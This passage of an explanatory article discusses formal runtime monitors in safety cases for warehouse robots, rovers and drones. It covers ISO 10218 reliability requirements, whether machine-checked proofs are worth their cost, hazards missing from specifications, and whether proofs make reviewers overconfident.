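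The team wrote the requirements for these measures in FRETish, the restricted English described earlier, and generated monitors with Copilot and R2U2. The monitors send their results to ground control, whose screens show figures such as the number of violations. In a test, the team moved a rover around on a table, took it off and put it back. The violations that the Copilot monitor counted coincided with implausible position and speed readings.

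The count of detected errors alone can't confirm the 99% estimate, because that also requires knowing how many errors the checks missed. One of the formulas may not match what the team intended. It requires "critical" position quality to become "low" within a second. The scale also has a "good" level, so if the three levels exclude each other, a rover whose position quality jumps straight from "critical" to "good" violates the formula.

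R2U2 ran only once a second, which limits the extra load on the rover but would be too slow for the warehouse rule. People at ground control see the figures, but these are not yet fed into the safety case automatically, a step Sljivo and colleagues leave to future work.

### Standards for robots and cars

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), part 1 of the standard ISO 10218, applies to robots in industry and excludes service robots in places where the public has access. Its safety requirements cover the performance of safety functions and the detection of their failures. They also cover speed and separation monitoring, which resembles the warehouse rule, and monitored standstill. (A mobile carrier like the warehouse robot would more naturally fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.)

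The revised ISO 10218 standard grades safety functions by reliability. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the automation company KEBA, one way to meet the minimum is to keep the probability of a dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. The manufacturer IDEC notes that the annex on performance requirements in part 1 is binding. Part 2 covers complete robot applications. According to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, designers following it can use a default level for each function or carry out a detailed risk assessment instead.

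This kind of failure rate does not measure whether the function is the right one. A monitor with the wrong deadline could operate for millions of hours without a hardware fault and accept run B every time.

For self-driving vehicles, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy refer to the UL 4600 standard and its safety performance indicators, which developers can monitor during operation.

### Is a proof worth its cost?

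Formal verification often takes a lot of effort, as Schirmer acknowledges, and easier methods find many errors. Luckcuck's *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. That figure leaves out any bugs that the field test missed, but it suggests that simulation is a sensible place to start.

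The proof may also strengthen a link that was already strong. Suppose the engineers estimate a 5% chance of error in each of the other four links in the warehouse safety case and a 1% chance in the monitor. A perfect proof would then lower the upper bound on the chance of any error from 21% to 20%.

The best reply is that a team can reuse the proof of a general-purpose monitor, which covers every formula that users load and still holds when they replace the planner. ASTM lists lower costs and shorter schedules among the benefits of run-time assurance, because developers can update the complex function after certification, but these benefits are expected rather than measured. A proof for a single rule can also be very small. The warehouse monitor has seven states (idle, the counter values from zero to four, and "violated") and four possible inputs, so an engineer has to check only 28 transitions.

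Code without a proof also has drawbacks. Schirmer and colleagues compare a six-line specification with 41 lines of handwritten pseudocode for the same rule. The rule is that after a command to climb, a drone's altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within a second. The pseudocode checks only the latest readings once the second is over, so it raises a false alarm if the drone climbs at once and then levels off. The example was meant to show that handwritten monitors are hard to understand, and the error supports that. But Schirmer and colleagues concede that most specification tools are academic, that engineers have to learn another language, and that companies are reluctant to replace code that regulators have already approved.

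### Hazards that no formula mentions

Critics also object that most hazards come from missing requirements. The sliding crate is one example, since neither *near* nor *stopped* involves the load.

The warehouse rule also does not account for people walking towards the robot. Suppose the robot keeps its full speed for 0.2 seconds after the first "near" sample and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It stops after exactly half a second, as the rule requires, and has travelled 0.525 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in that time. Together they cover 1.275 metres, but the distance between them at the first "near" sample may have been only 1.2 metres. In that case the robot hits the person just before it stops, even though a correct monitor reports no violation.

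Writing the formal specification sometimes reveals such gaps, something a proof about the monitor can't do. Schirmer and colleagues note that a specification language can make engineers consider details they had left out, such as which value to use when a reading doesn't exist. The solver that Dauer and colleagues used also exposed problems, but most were mistakes in existing rules, not missing rules.

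The York method probably helps more here because its monitors include incident reports from operators, which can reveal a hazard that nobody anticipated. If warehouse staff report every crate that falls off a robot, the engineers will learn about the sliding problem, though only after it has happened.

### Does a proof make people too confident?

A reviewer who sees a machine-checked proof in a safety case may examine the rest of the argument less carefully. Even specialists sometimes overstate what has been proved. Schirmer writes that monitors in runtime verification are, in general, correct by construction because the translation from specification to code is formally proved. This is true of some monitors, such as VeriMon, but not of MonPoly, which was found to have errors when compared with VeriMon. Luckcuck observes that myths both for and against formal methods have persisted for decades.

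The closest experimental evidence on whether a proof causes overconfidence is the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues. People who knew formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right, but they were judging specifications, not proofs, so the study doesn't show that a proof has this effect.

Engineers can write each assumption of the proof into the safety case as a separate claim, such as "the compiler is correct" or "samples arrive ten times a second". Each claim then needs its own evidence and, under the York method, its own challenge. This would make the limits of the proof visible, but reviewers might still overlook them. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same safety case, with the proof included for only one group, and counting how many planted errors each group finds in the rest of the case. None of the reader studies described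 earlier did this.
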